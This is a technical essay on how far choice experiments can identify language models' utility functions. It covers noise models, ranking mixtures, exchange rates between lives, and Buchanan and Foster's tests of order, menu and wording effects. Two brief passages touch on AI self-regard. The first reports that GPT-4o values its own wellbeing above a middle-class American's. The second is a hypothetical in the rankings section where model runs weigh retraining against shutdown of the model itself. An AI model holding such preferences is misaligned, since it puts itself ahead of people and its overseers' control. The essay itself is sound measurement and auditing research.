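The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit has a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 2n parameters for n outcomes. We can set one mean to 0 and one variance to 1 by convention, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Each pair of outcomes has one choice probability, so there are n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. With three outcomes, there are four unknowns and three probabilities. With four, there are six of each, and with 500, there are 998 unknowns and 124,750 probabilities.

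With only three outcomes, even exact data can't determine whether the middle one is closer in utility to the best or the worst. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 89% of the time. If all the variances are equal, B is exactly halfway between A and C. Now suppose the standard deviations are 4 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. The Thurstonian formula divides each gap in mean utility by the square root of the sum of the two variances, which is 5 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 4 for A and C. Gaps in the proportions 5, 3 and 8 then give results in the proportions 1, 1 and 2, the same as with equal variances. So the three percentages can stay the same even though A is now much further from B than B is from C. Exchanging the standard deviations of A and C reverses this.

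With fewer probabilities than unknowns, we generally cannot solve for all the unknowns. Even with enough probabilities, we may not be able to, because many of them may repeat the same information. *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences* (2016) makes this point about models of perception. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which all the means are equal, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the variances are. With 500 outcomes, we would have 124,750 exact probabilities, all of them 50%, and could not tell which outcomes had large variances.

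A less extreme case than complete indifference has a similar effect. A model might sort outcomes into good and bad, with one mean utility for all the good outcomes and a lower one for all the bad. Between two outcomes in the same group, it chooses each half the time. How often it chooses a good outcome over a bad one depends only on the gap between the means and the sum of the two variances. A variance of 1 for every outcome therefore gives the same data as 1.5 for the good ones and 0.5 for the bad ones, and adding thousands of outcomes to both groups would not show which is correct.

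This model also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes vary independently. That may be false for a language model that reasons before choosing, since reasoning about suffering in one run could raise the utilities of both a patient's recovery and a fall in poverty. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study normally distributed utilities that can be correlated. They prove that pairwise choices among three or more options never identify the means and correlations, however many choices are collected, because infinitely many other combinations fit equally well. Asking for the best of three options does identify them, apart from the zero, the scale and any random shift that affects all options alike.

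### How weakly the data test the noise assumption

The Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances differ only in the curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability, which is logistic in the first and normal in the second. If A is chosen over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will be chosen over C 88% of the time, while the Thurstonian model predicts 89%. With exact probabilities, we could see which prediction was right, or that neither was.

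With real data, it takes roughly 4,000 answers about A and C for a difference of one percentage point to reach two standard errors. Even then, a conventional test would detect the difference only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 8,000 answers. These figures assume we already know both 73% rates exactly. Pooling thousands of pairs helps, but only if the model of the utilities is otherwise right.

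More lopsided pairs distinguish the curves with fewer answers. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.5%. About 700 answers put these predictions two standard errors apart. But rates so close to 100% are sensitive to occasional errors. If the language model printed a random letter in 1.5% of its answers, the normal curve would also predict about 98.8%.

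The choice of curve hardly affects the ranking, but it can change the utility gaps considerably. If the model picks the same outcome from a pair 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9 times as large as the gap behind a 73% preference on the logistic curve, but 5.0 times as large on the normal curve. The two curves would therefore give a researcher different estimates of how much worse an asteroid strike is than losing a kayak. The data that could decide between the curves are choice probabilities near 0% or 100%, which occasional errors distort the most.

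A language model's use of softmax doesn't guarantee that each option has a single score that works across all questions. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax formula is exactly equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise (Gumbel noise) to each output score and picking the highest. So if a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, the logistic curve does describe the last step. But those scores belong to the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. We can always write the log-odds for one question as a difference between two scores. We have to test whether the same score for the kayak works in every question about the kayak, so that for options X, Y and Z, the gap between X and Z equals the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z.

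### What lotteries add

The classic method of gambles measures the gaps between utilities without assuming a noise curve. The researcher offers the model a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, then varies p until the model is indifferent. If the model values lotteries by their average utility, B's utility is then a fraction p of the way from C's to A's. Economists describe the resulting scale as unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means we can change it only by multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

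Here we need to assume only one thing about the noise, that an even split means indifference. With equal variances, B is halfway between A and C, so the model should be indifferent when p is 50%. With standard deviations of 4, 3 and 0, B is three eighths of the way from C to A, so the model should be indifferent when p is 37.5%. A modest number of answers could distinguish these two cases, whereas no number of answers about the three original pairs could.

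Identifying a utility function from choices over lotteries involves assuming expected utility and assuming that the model takes the stated probabilities at face value. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if each choice comes from an expected-utility function drawn at random, choices over lotteries identify how often each function occurs. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that choices generally do not identify these frequencies when the functions may depart from expected utility, even if every function assigns higher utility to better odds of better prizes. For weighted utility, one family of departures, that condition is enough to restore uniqueness.

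### Mixtures of rankings

H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced the general random utility model around 1960. Applied to a language model, it assumes only that the language model draws a complete ranking of the options on each run, with fixed probabilities, and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models are special cases, since random utilities always produce a random ranking.

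Choices between pairs identify very little under the general model. Suppose every pair from A, B and C splits 50–50. The language model could be drawing the ranking A over B over C half the time and its reverse the other half. It could also be splitting its draws evenly between B over A over C and the reverse, C over A over B. Pairwise choices are also a weak test of the general model. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the conditions they must meet for three options, called the triangle inequalities. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, the inequalities require only that A beat C at least 46% of the time.

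With three options, adding the menu of all three solves the problem. Suppose the model picks B over C 70% of the time but picks B from the full menu only 45% of the time. The difference must come from runs in which B ranked above C but below A, so the ranking A over B over C has probability 25%. We can find the other five probabilities in the same way. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, credits Block and Marschak with the result that exact data on every menu determine the ranking probabilities when there are at most three options.

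With four options this is no longer so. Turansick presents a counterexample that Peter Fishburn published in 1998. One language model follows each of these rankings half the time:

- a > b > c > d
- b > a > d > c

Another follows each of these half the time:

- a > b > d > c
- b > a > c > d

On any menu with both a and b, both models pick each of them half the time. If the menu has only one of the two, they always pick it. If it has only c and d, they pick each half the time. The models therefore behave identically on every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

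Suppose a is treatment for patients, b is books for schools, c is retraining the language model and d is shutting it down. In the first model, the runs that rank treatment above books also rank retraining above shutdown, while in the second they rank shutdown above retraining. An auditor might want to know which is true, but she could not find out even from perfect choice data. The data would show how often treatment beats books and how often retraining beats shutdown, but not how often both happen in the same run.

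Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, for any option and any split of the others into two groups, perfect choice data determine how often the model ranks all of one group above that option and all of the other below it. The data don't always determine how often a particular order within the upper group occurs with a particular order within the lower one.

Turansick uses this to show exactly when only one mixture of rankings fits. A mixture is unique unless it contains two rankings that have the same options above some point but order them differently, and that also order the options below that point differently. Swapping the lower parts of two such rankings gives two new rankings, and moving some probability from the original pair to the new pair leaves every choice probability unchanged. In Fishburn's example, the point falls between the top two options and the bottom two.

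This applies even to data that the Luce model fits perfectly. The Luce model gives every ranking some probability. With four or more options, suitable pairs therefore always exist, and Turansick notes that other mixtures of rankings will always also fit the data. If we assume the Luce model, its utilities are still unique up to a constant, but a perfect fit doesn't establish that the language model has those utilities plus noise rather than a different mixture of rankings.

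We could restore uniqueness by ruling out some rankings in advance, but we would have to rule out many. Chambers and Turansick prove that with n options, the data can identify the probabilities of the remaining rankings only if there are at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 of them. That limit is 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four options, 50 of 120 for five, and 1,794 of 362,880 (less than 0.5%) for nine. Small sets can work if we choose them well. For example, if we knew that a model used only the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox, its choices would determine how often it used each.

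There may be a better remedy for language models. A researcher can save the reasoning text from one run, then ask about patients and schools after one copy and about retraining and shutdown after another, which she can't do with a person. If the saved text alone determines the ranking, repeating this over many runs would show which preferences go together. Otherwise, the method would not work.

### Exchange rates between lives

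The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are the results that depend most on these distinctions. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also report that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

To compute the rates, they take a set of goods, such as lives in different countries, and a set of quantities. They treat each combination as an outcome and fit utilities from pairwise choices as usual. For each good X, they then fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities of the different quantities N:

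U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

They drop the good if this curve's mean squared error against the fitted utilities is above 0.05. For the remaining goods, they use the curves to find how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of units of another, then combine the results from both directions into a single rate.

These rates don't depend on the arbitrary choice of utility scale. If ten American lives and one Japanese life have equal utility, the model is indifferent between them. Any increasing transformation of the utilities preserves that indifference, and so does doubling the utilities and the temperature together. Using a normal curve instead of a logistic one doesn't affect it, because in both models an even split means equal utility. If a researcher asked GPT-4o to choose between these two options and found an even split in each order, she would have evidence for the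 exchange rate without fitting a curve.

Rankings can also put bounds on an exchange rate, a weaker claim that needs no noise model or curve. Suppose the model usually picks one Japanese life over five American lives, but usually picks 20 American lives over one Japanese life. As long as it always ranks more American lives above fewer, its exchange rate is between 5 and 20 American lives per Japanese life.

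Narrowing the range to a single number requires a curve relating utility to the number of lives. Suppose the fitted utility of the Japanese life is exactly halfway between those of five and 20 American lives. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the exchange rate is 10. If it rises in a straight line between those two points, the rate is 12.5. The difference is small, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. The choice of curve matters more when the quantities in the questions are far apart, or when the exchange rate is outside their range.

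A single rate also hides any difference in slope. If the utility curves were ln(N) for American lives and 0.8 ln(N) + 2.3 for Japanese lives, one Japanese life would be worth about ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 400, or four each. Starting from one American life instead gives about 1/18 of a Japanese life, a quantity that no sensible question would offer. Combining the two directions produces one number, but the rate is the same at every quantity only if both curves have the same slope.

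The size of the rate depends heavily on how strongly the model prefers saving more lives. If the utilities are Bradley–Terry and both curves have a slope of 1, a rate of ten to one means the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 91% of the time. With a slope of 0.2, the same rate means it does so only 61% of the time, and it would also pick ten American lives over one American life only 61% of the time. The high rate would then be due as much to the model's weak preference for saving more lives as to any national bias. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that newer models almost always rank larger numbers of lives saved above smaller ones, but the slope can't be inferred from that ranking.

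Shallow slopes also magnify errors. The permitted mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22. An error of that size in a curve at the relevant quantity would change the exchange rate by a factor of 1.25 if the slope were 1, and by a factor of 3 if it were 0.2. Published rates should therefore be reported with their slopes, a range of uncertainty, and the quantities at which they hold.

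An even split may also not reflect indifference. Suppose a model picks the larger number of lives in half its runs and picks Japan regardless of the numbers in the other half. Offered one Japanese life or N American lives, it will split evenly whether N is 2, 10 or 1,000. No exchange rate describes this model, yet fitted curves would still cross somewhere and produce one. A strong bias towards the letter "A" could have the same effect once the researcher averages the two orders. She can check for both problems by offering one Japanese life against many values of N and plotting how often the model picks the Japanese life, separately for each order. A curve that falls steeply through 50% near N = 10 in both orders would support the reported rate, while a long flat stretch at 50% would count against it.

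## Measuring the effects of order, menu and wording

A fitted utility is supposed to give each outcome, such as the kayak, one number that stays the same whatever we compare the outcome with and however we phrase the question. Buchanan and Foster test whether language models' choices are this consistent, using twelve models and a series of simple investment decisions. They also make the strongest case that utilities are easier to identify in language models than in people, because a researcher can read a model's output scores instead of inferring them from its answers.

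### What the softmax result proves

Their argument starts from the fact that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each score and picking the highest total, which makes it a random utility model. The total for token i is u(i) + τε(i), where u(i) is its output score, τ is the temperature, and each ε(i) is an independent draw that falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)).

To prove the equivalence, fix the draw for token i. Token i wins if every other token j draws less than ε(i) + (u(i) − u(j))/τ. The draws are independent, so we can multiply the chances of these events together. Averaging the product over all possible values of ε(i) gives 1/K, where

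K = Σ exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ)

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. 1/K is the softmax formula.

In the slides for their conference talk, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026), Buchanan and Foster insist that this equivalence is "not an analogy". They are right, but the proof doesn't depend on what the scores measure. It also works when the model is completing "The capital of France is", and it would work for scores from a random number generator. For a single menu we could invent the choice percentages, since the logarithms of any positive percentages will serve as scores. So no single prompt could contradict the proposition, and the proposition can't be evidence that a model has preferences. That evidence has to come from comparing prompts to see whether an option keeps its score advantage when the order, menu or wording changes. Buchanan and Foster accept this, and treat such stability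 as something to test rather than a consequence of the architecture.

Access to the scores is still an advantage. Twenty sampled answers will almost always be unanimous whether a model picks an option 99.9% or 99.99% of the time, but the corresponding score gaps, 6.9 and 9.2, are easy to tell apart. The researcher also doesn't have to guess the shape of the noise, though she still has to assume that κ, the factor that turns utility into score, is the same in every prompt.

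### The portfolio task

Each prompt offers two portfolios, A and B, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ (how widely the returns vary), both in percent. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open models and estimated the choices of five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, mainly from repeated answers. In the main experiment, no model reasoned before answering.

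They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A model with β = 0 cares only about expected return, and a positive β means that it is averse to risk. Writing R for σ² + μ², they fit the gap between the two scores to the differences between the portfolios:

score(A) − score(B) = α + κΔμ − κβΔR

Here α is any constant advantage of the option labelled A. The coefficient on return gives κ, and β is minus the coefficient on R divided by κ.

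This solves the scale problem by convention, by setting one unit of utility equal to one percentage point of return. β doesn't depend on κ or on the temperature, so we can compare it between models. κ still mixes strength of preference with noise. It ranges from 0.039 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

The form of V also affects whether risk aversion can be identified. Buchanan and Foster cite a proof by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester that some standard models of risky choice can't identify it, because the utility gap between two prospects vanishes as risk aversion grows. An extremely cautious chooser's decisions then look like coin flips. The quadratic formula avoids this problem because the gap changes steadily with β.

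All twelve estimates of β are positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a menu offers A, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B, with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. B's return is 7 points higher, but its R is also 419 higher (544 versus 125).

| | Qwen 3 14B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, β | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Utility advantage of B, 7 − 419β | 5.74 | 2.39 |
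| Scale, κ | 0.632 | 0.098 |
| Score advantage of B | 3.63 | 0.23 |
| Chance of choosing B | 97% | 56% |

Most of the difference between Qwen's 97% and Ministral's 56% comes from scale rather than from Ministral's greater caution. Qwen's score advantage is about 15 times Ministral's, with a factor of 6.4 from the scale κ and a factor of 2.4 from risk aversion. Ministral would choose B 64% of the time with Qwen's risk aversion and its own scale, and 82% of the time with Qwen's scale and its own risk aversion.

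Both models rank B first. Any model with β below 7/419 (about 0.017) would do the same, and all twelve models are below that threshold. Risk aversion changes the ranking only on other menus. If B's standard deviation were 30% instead of 20%, Qwen would still choose B 94% of the time, but Ministral would choose it only 42% of the time.

### Where the models are consistent

Before fitting any utilities, Buchanan and Foster ran consistency tests, each scored from 0 to 1. All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity, meaning that they always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000. The transitivity test uses only triples in which the model prefers A to B and B to C, and checks whether it also prefers A to C, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.5.

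These results make it reasonable to speak of a ranking within this task, but they are weaker evidence about the sizes of the gaps in that ranking. A model can pass the monotonicity test by comparing the numbers (12 is more than 5, and 10 is less than 20), whatever its attitude to risk, and every positive value of β predicts the same perfect score.

### Order

The models did much worse when both portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity score is 1 for a model that splits evenly between "A" and "B", as an unbiased chooser would, and 0 for one that always gives the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they gave one letter more than 95% of the probability. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836, equivalent to a split of 58 to 42.

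GPT-4o's score of 0.009 supports the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that it answers with a fixed letter when it is indifferent. It doesn't follow that a fixed letter means indifference. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the same letter won in both orders. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 42% of comparisons designed to be equally attractive, and in 14% of ordinary trade-offs, where one option had a higher return and a higher risk. Their main text says that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same. The 14% figure contradicts this, because in those trade-offs the order of the options decided the investment.

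To remove the bias, they present every menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two score gaps:

corrected gap = ½ × (gap in the first order − gap in the swapped order)

Both gaps are A's score minus B's. If position adds the same amount to A's score each time, that amount cancels, but the utility difference remains because its sign reverses. This method recovers the whole utility gap, whereas averaging the percentages shrank a gap of 1.0 to 0.03 in the earlier example.

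The position effect varies from menu to menu, but the correction works regardless. On the menus that Buchanan and Foster chose for statistical efficiency, Qwen 3 8B had an average pull of 0.30 towards the first option. On random menus from the same grid, it had a pull of about 0.97 towards the second. A single published figure for a model's position bias may therefore depend on the menus as much as on the model.

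The correction fails when order changes the trade-off itself. Suppose a model had a β of 0.008 when the riskier option came first and 0.002 when it came second. The corrected gaps would give a β of 0.005, which is wrong for both orders. Fitting β separately to the menus with the riskier option first would reveal this, but a single pair of presentations would not, because any two score gaps can be split exactly into a utility part and a position part.

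Swapping the options also does not show whether models favour the letter "A" or the first place in the list. Which one they favour affects predictions for tasks where options have no letters, such as choosing from a list of search results. *GYROval* cites experiments in which the letter mattered more. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

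Other studies find much smaller order effects, at least on average. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten possible responses in balanced positions, and found that position had a negligible effect on which culture's response the models chose. However, it pooled all 17 models, so opposite biases could cancel. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the "unknown" option between three positions changed the overall rate of abstention by less than three percentage points, but 7.8% of the individual questions flipped between an answer and an abstention. Balancing positions can make an average trustworthy while leaving individual comparisons unreliable, which matters because a utility scale is built from individual comparisons.

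### Adding an inferior option

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when a third option joins the menu. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio C with a lower return and a higher risk than both. Their index is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log-odds of A over B. It equals 1 if C has no effect. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the change were the same on every menu, Gemma's score would mean that an inferior option multiplied or divided the odds by about 15, and Llama's that it changed them by a factor of about 1.2. (A mixture of several utility functions can also violate IIA, so a failure doesn't by itself prove that C changed the value of A or B.)

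The ranking of models on this index partly reflects scale. D is a change in scores, and a model with a small κ has small score gaps, so it can get a high index even if C disturbs its trade-offs considerably. Dividing D by κ expresses the disturbance in percentage points of return. On the same rough assumption, the disturbance is about 1.8 points for Gemma and a little over 4 for Llama, which reverses their order on the index.

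In the worked menu, Ministral preferred B to A by 0.23 in log-odds. Its IIA score of 0.824 is good, but it corresponds to a change of about 0.36, so adding an inferior third option could reverse that preference. Qwen 3 14B scored only 0.322, which corresponds to a change of about 1.65, but this is too small to reverse its preference of 3.63. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering is fairly stable while the intensity of its preferences is not, but the ordering may also change when the model only slightly prefers one option to another.

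The sample of menus also affects the estimated scale, κ. Replacing the efficient menus with random ones changed β little but raised κ in all seven open models, by between 7% and 47%. We would expect this if score gaps levelled off as utility gaps grew, because the efficient design favours large ones. The rise is a reason to doubt that κ is the same for every prompt, and therefore to trust the trade-off between risk and return more than the fitted distances between portfolios.

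### Installing a known utility function

Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on a model whose risk attitude they had set. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting its weights until its score gaps matched those of a chosen utility function, then estimated β from menus not used in training. The estimates were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors they report, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The errors are still small in practice, at 13% and 1%, so the method finds a utility function of the assumed form when one is present.

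This result does not show whether an ordinary model has such a function. The training target and the regression use the same formula, so success was likely once the training worked. An earlier version of the training, which did not penalize changes in the odds when an inferior option appeared, is more informative. Its models matched both targets to four decimal places with an almost perfect fit, but scored only 0.587 and 0.355 on IIA. A researcher who tested only pairs would have found what looked like an excellent utility function, but it would have predicted choices from menus of three poorly.

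Adding penalties for order and menu effects raised the IIA scores to 0.800 and 0.948. Reflexivity rose from 0.61 to 0.99 in the model with the lower target and fell slightly in the other, from close to 1 to 0.99. The failures are therefore not inevitable in language models. Buchanan and Foster report tests of wording only for the original models, so it is unclear whether an installed risk attitude would persist when a question is rephrased.

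### Wording and roles

The open models also received the same menus in a compact layout with little conversational text and in a rewording with neutral synonyms. Monotonicity stayed at 1.000 throughout. Risk aversion was steady in some models, with β between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for Gemma 4 and between 0.0031 and 0.0036 for Qwen 3 8B.

In other models, β changed with the wording or layout. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 with the original wording to 0.0043 with either alternative. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with the neutral rewording and to 0.00015 in the compact layout, where the model was practically indifferent to risk. These changes are as large as the differences between developers that the study emphasises. They can also reverse a choice. On the menu where B has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, the estimates imply that Ministral chooses B 42% of the time with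 the original wording and 59% with the compact one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in models' answers to questions about values. They put 180 survey questions to five models and varied only whether the answer options ran from high to low or low to high, and whether the model replied with a number or the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers.

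They also asked models to compare cover letters written in culturally different tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. They regard the three roles as trivial variations, which is debatable because a career coach might reasonably look for different qualities in a letter than a hiring manager does. The effect of reversing a list of answers is harder to justify.

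### Allowing a neutral answer

Forced choice also restricts the menu by leaving out any option to decline. Khan and colleagues tested how much this affects the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above others. They asked the model to compare every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair, so every country received the same score.

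They conclude that such rankings are largely constructed by the method of asking. The result does show that GPT-4o doesn't express the ranking when it has an alternative. It doesn't show that the forced answers are meaningless. A model that had learned that people disapprove of ranking nationalities would also answer "No preference", whatever it would do if it had one ambulance to send and two calls. An auditor concerned with dispatching ambulances needs the forced choice, provided that it survives changes of order and wording. (Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, so their experiment is not an exact replication.)

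A neutral answer also may not mean equal utility. If it does, a model that expresses no preference between ten lives in one country and ten in another should prefer eleven lives in either country to ten in the other. If it still answers "No preference" when one country has eleven, it is declining to compare the options, and no utility function can represent that answer as a tie.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked for their preferences directly, the models gave a neutral answer between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and some, including Qwen 3 8B, mostly answered "Depends". "Depends" is a sensible reply to a vague moral question, but it leaves the ranking incomplete. The study excluded neutral answers when it computed rankings, so each ranking covers only the questions on which the model stated a preference. For some models,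 these are a small and perhaps unusual part of the list.

In all these experiments, nobody knows the right answer. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) avoids this problem by describing a user whose preferences are stated outright. The user might prefer stable sales to volatile ones and be indifferent between vivid and muted colours. Given the same description each time, the model is asked to report the stated preference, make a forced choice for the user, or choose from a menu that includes indifference. If it reports the indifference correctly but consistently picks the vivid colour when forced, the forced choices show a preference that the user does not have.

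### Choice with frames

The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe these effects in general terms by replacing the ordinary choice problem, a menu A, with a pair (A, f), where f is a frame. A frame is any observable feature of the situation that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as their order or which of them is the default.

Some things outside a menu are relevant to the choice and so are not frames. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who chooses a different man for each woman. The woman is not on the menu of men, but she is clearly relevant. In the portfolio task, the order of A and B is a frame, while a sentence saying that the investor retires next year would be information. Roles such as career coach fall between the two, and the analyst has to decide whether to treat them as frames or as information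 before calling a change in the answers an inconsistency.

Once she has a list of frames, she can average over them, but she has to choose weights. Equal weights are natural for two orders, but there is no natural way to weight a compact table against a full sentence. The average will predict the model's behaviour in use if users' prompts contain the frames in roughly the same proportions as the weights. It may not match any utility function that the model follows in a particular frame, as the example with a β of 0.005 showed.

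She can also model the frames, as the term α does for position. This keeps the utility gaps and can predict choices in each frame separately, but it requires an assumption about how frames work. A constant α is wrong for Qwen 3 8B, whose favoured position depends on the menu, and the corresponding formula for wording is hard to specify.

The most cautious approach is to keep only the rankings that hold in every frame. For pairs, Salant and Rubinstein rank x above y if the person chooses x in every frame. For a language model whose answers are partly random, we can require it to choose x more than half the time in each frame. In the menu with returns of 5% and 12%, Qwen 3 14B's average position effect of 1.38 would change its rate of choosing B from 97% to about 90% with B second and 99% with B first, so the ranking holds. Ministral's effect of 0.38 would give 46% with B second and 65% with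 B first, so we would drop its preference for B.

This approach needs no weights and no formula, but it gives up the utility gaps, and adding frames can only remove rankings. It may also fail to describe choices from larger menus. Salant and Rubinstein imagine someone who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one, so she never picks the middle of three options. When she chooses between two options, she picks each in one of the moods, so no ranking holds in both, and the pairwise results don't explain why she avoids the middle option. A model that sometimes plays a helpful character and sometimes a contrary one would choose in the same way. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a stricter rule that covers larger menus, under which x is above y only if y is never chosen, in any frame, from any menu that contains x. Their rule is safer for language models because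 inferior options often affect the models' choices.

A ranking that holds in every frame is not necessarily a preference. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person considers only the first few options that catch her attention and picks the one she likes best. One option ranks above another however many she considers only if it is both more noticeable and better liked. Her choices alone don't reveal which ordering, by noticeability or by liking, is her preference. Similarly, a language model that favoured familiar names would do so in every order and layout.

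The analyst should therefore choose frames with particular rival explanations in mind. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists possible ways of answering a reasoning test, such as understanding the question or memorising a link between letters and answers. It proves that a test identifies a property exactly when any two of these ways that differ in the property also give different responses somewhere in the test. Two well-chosen conditions, out of the 36 in the full design, were enough to pick out the ideal reasoner among seven candidates. A large set of rephrasings that all kept the same letters would not have been enough, because it couldn't expose a model that had memorised which letters go with which answers. The proof covers only the ways of answering on the list.

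### Models that reason before answering

Buchanan and Foster present their estimates as a model's preference before it reasons. If the model writes out its reasoning first, those initial scores no longer give its choice probability, which is the average over reasoning texts described earlier. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) decomposes the probability of an answer to a reasoning problem in the same way.

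Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning texts focus on growth and lead to a log-odds of 4 in favour of the riskier portfolio, while 30% focus on losses and lead to a log-odds of −2. The model picks the riskier portfolio 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, or 72% overall. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. If the model answered without reasoning, its probability of picking the riskier portfolio needn't be close to either 72% or 90%.

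Reasoning before choosing can change a model's choices substantially, so we can't assume that it only sharpens the initial scores. Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Estimated risk aversion fell by about 45% in Llama 3.1 8B and 43% in Ministral, and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. Position bias became stronger in all four, and in Qwen it changed direction. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a mathematical task with right answers, and found that its immediate next-token probabilities gave 21.4% accuracy, while its answers after reasoning gave 9.0%.

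Comparisons of this kind often change the wording too. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) asks all the models the same question as *Utility Engineering*, but it tells the reasoning models to take their time and finish with a line in a set format, while the others must reply with only a letter. Ministral and Llama changed so much with the layout alone that a researcher would need a third condition, with the longer instructions but reasoning switched off, to know whether the wording or the reasoning caused a difference.

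Access to the scores also saves much less work. A researcher can sample many reasoning texts, read the exact probability of "A" at the end of each, and average those probabilities. In the example with growth and losses, 100 texts would give a standard error of about 4.0 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 from counting the answers in 100 runs. The difference is small because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which reasoning text the model writes, and reading the final scores doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

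## Testing whether one utility function fits all the answers

Experiments on order, menus and wording test for particular inconsistencies. An analyst can also check whether any single utility function could have produced a whole set of answers. Economists have had a test of this kind since 1967, when Sydney Afriat identified the conditions under which a finite list of purchases fits a utility function.

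### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a language model has $10 to spend on meals and books for a school. In the first round, meals cost $1 and books cost $2, and the model buys two meals and four books. In the second round, the prices are swapped, and it buys four meals and two books. Each basket would have cost only $8 in the other round. In the first round, the model could have bought the second basket and had $2 left over, so its choice reveals a preference for the first basket, assuming the extra $2 had some value. By the same reasoning, the second round reveals the opposite preference, so no utility function fits both purchases.

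The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the chooser bought A when she could have afforded B, or if a chain of such purchases links A to B. She violates GARP if she buys B in any round where A would have cost strictly less than she spent.

Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits them. For every basket, the function must assign a higher number to some basket close to it. Without this requirement, a function that assigned every basket the same number would fit any purchases. Afriat's theorem works with whatever budgets the analyst has, whereas the theorem on the weak axiom needs choices from every menu of two or three items.

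To find a utility function that fits, the analyst looks for numbers that satisfy Afriat's inequalities. For any two rounds s and t,

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at round t's prices − amount spent in round t)

Here u(s) is the utility of the basket bought in round s, and λ(t) is a positive number that converts dollars into utility in round t. Usually, many sets of values for u and λ satisfy the inequalities. Suppose the model had instead bought four meals and three books in the first round, and three meals and four books in the second. Each basket would have cost $11 in the other round, $1 over budget. The inequalities then require only that the second basket's utility exceed the first's by no more than λ(1), and that the first's exceed the second's by no more than λ(2). Since λ(1) and λ(2) can be any positive numbers, either basket can have the higher utility, so the purchases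 pass the test without showing which basket the model prefers.

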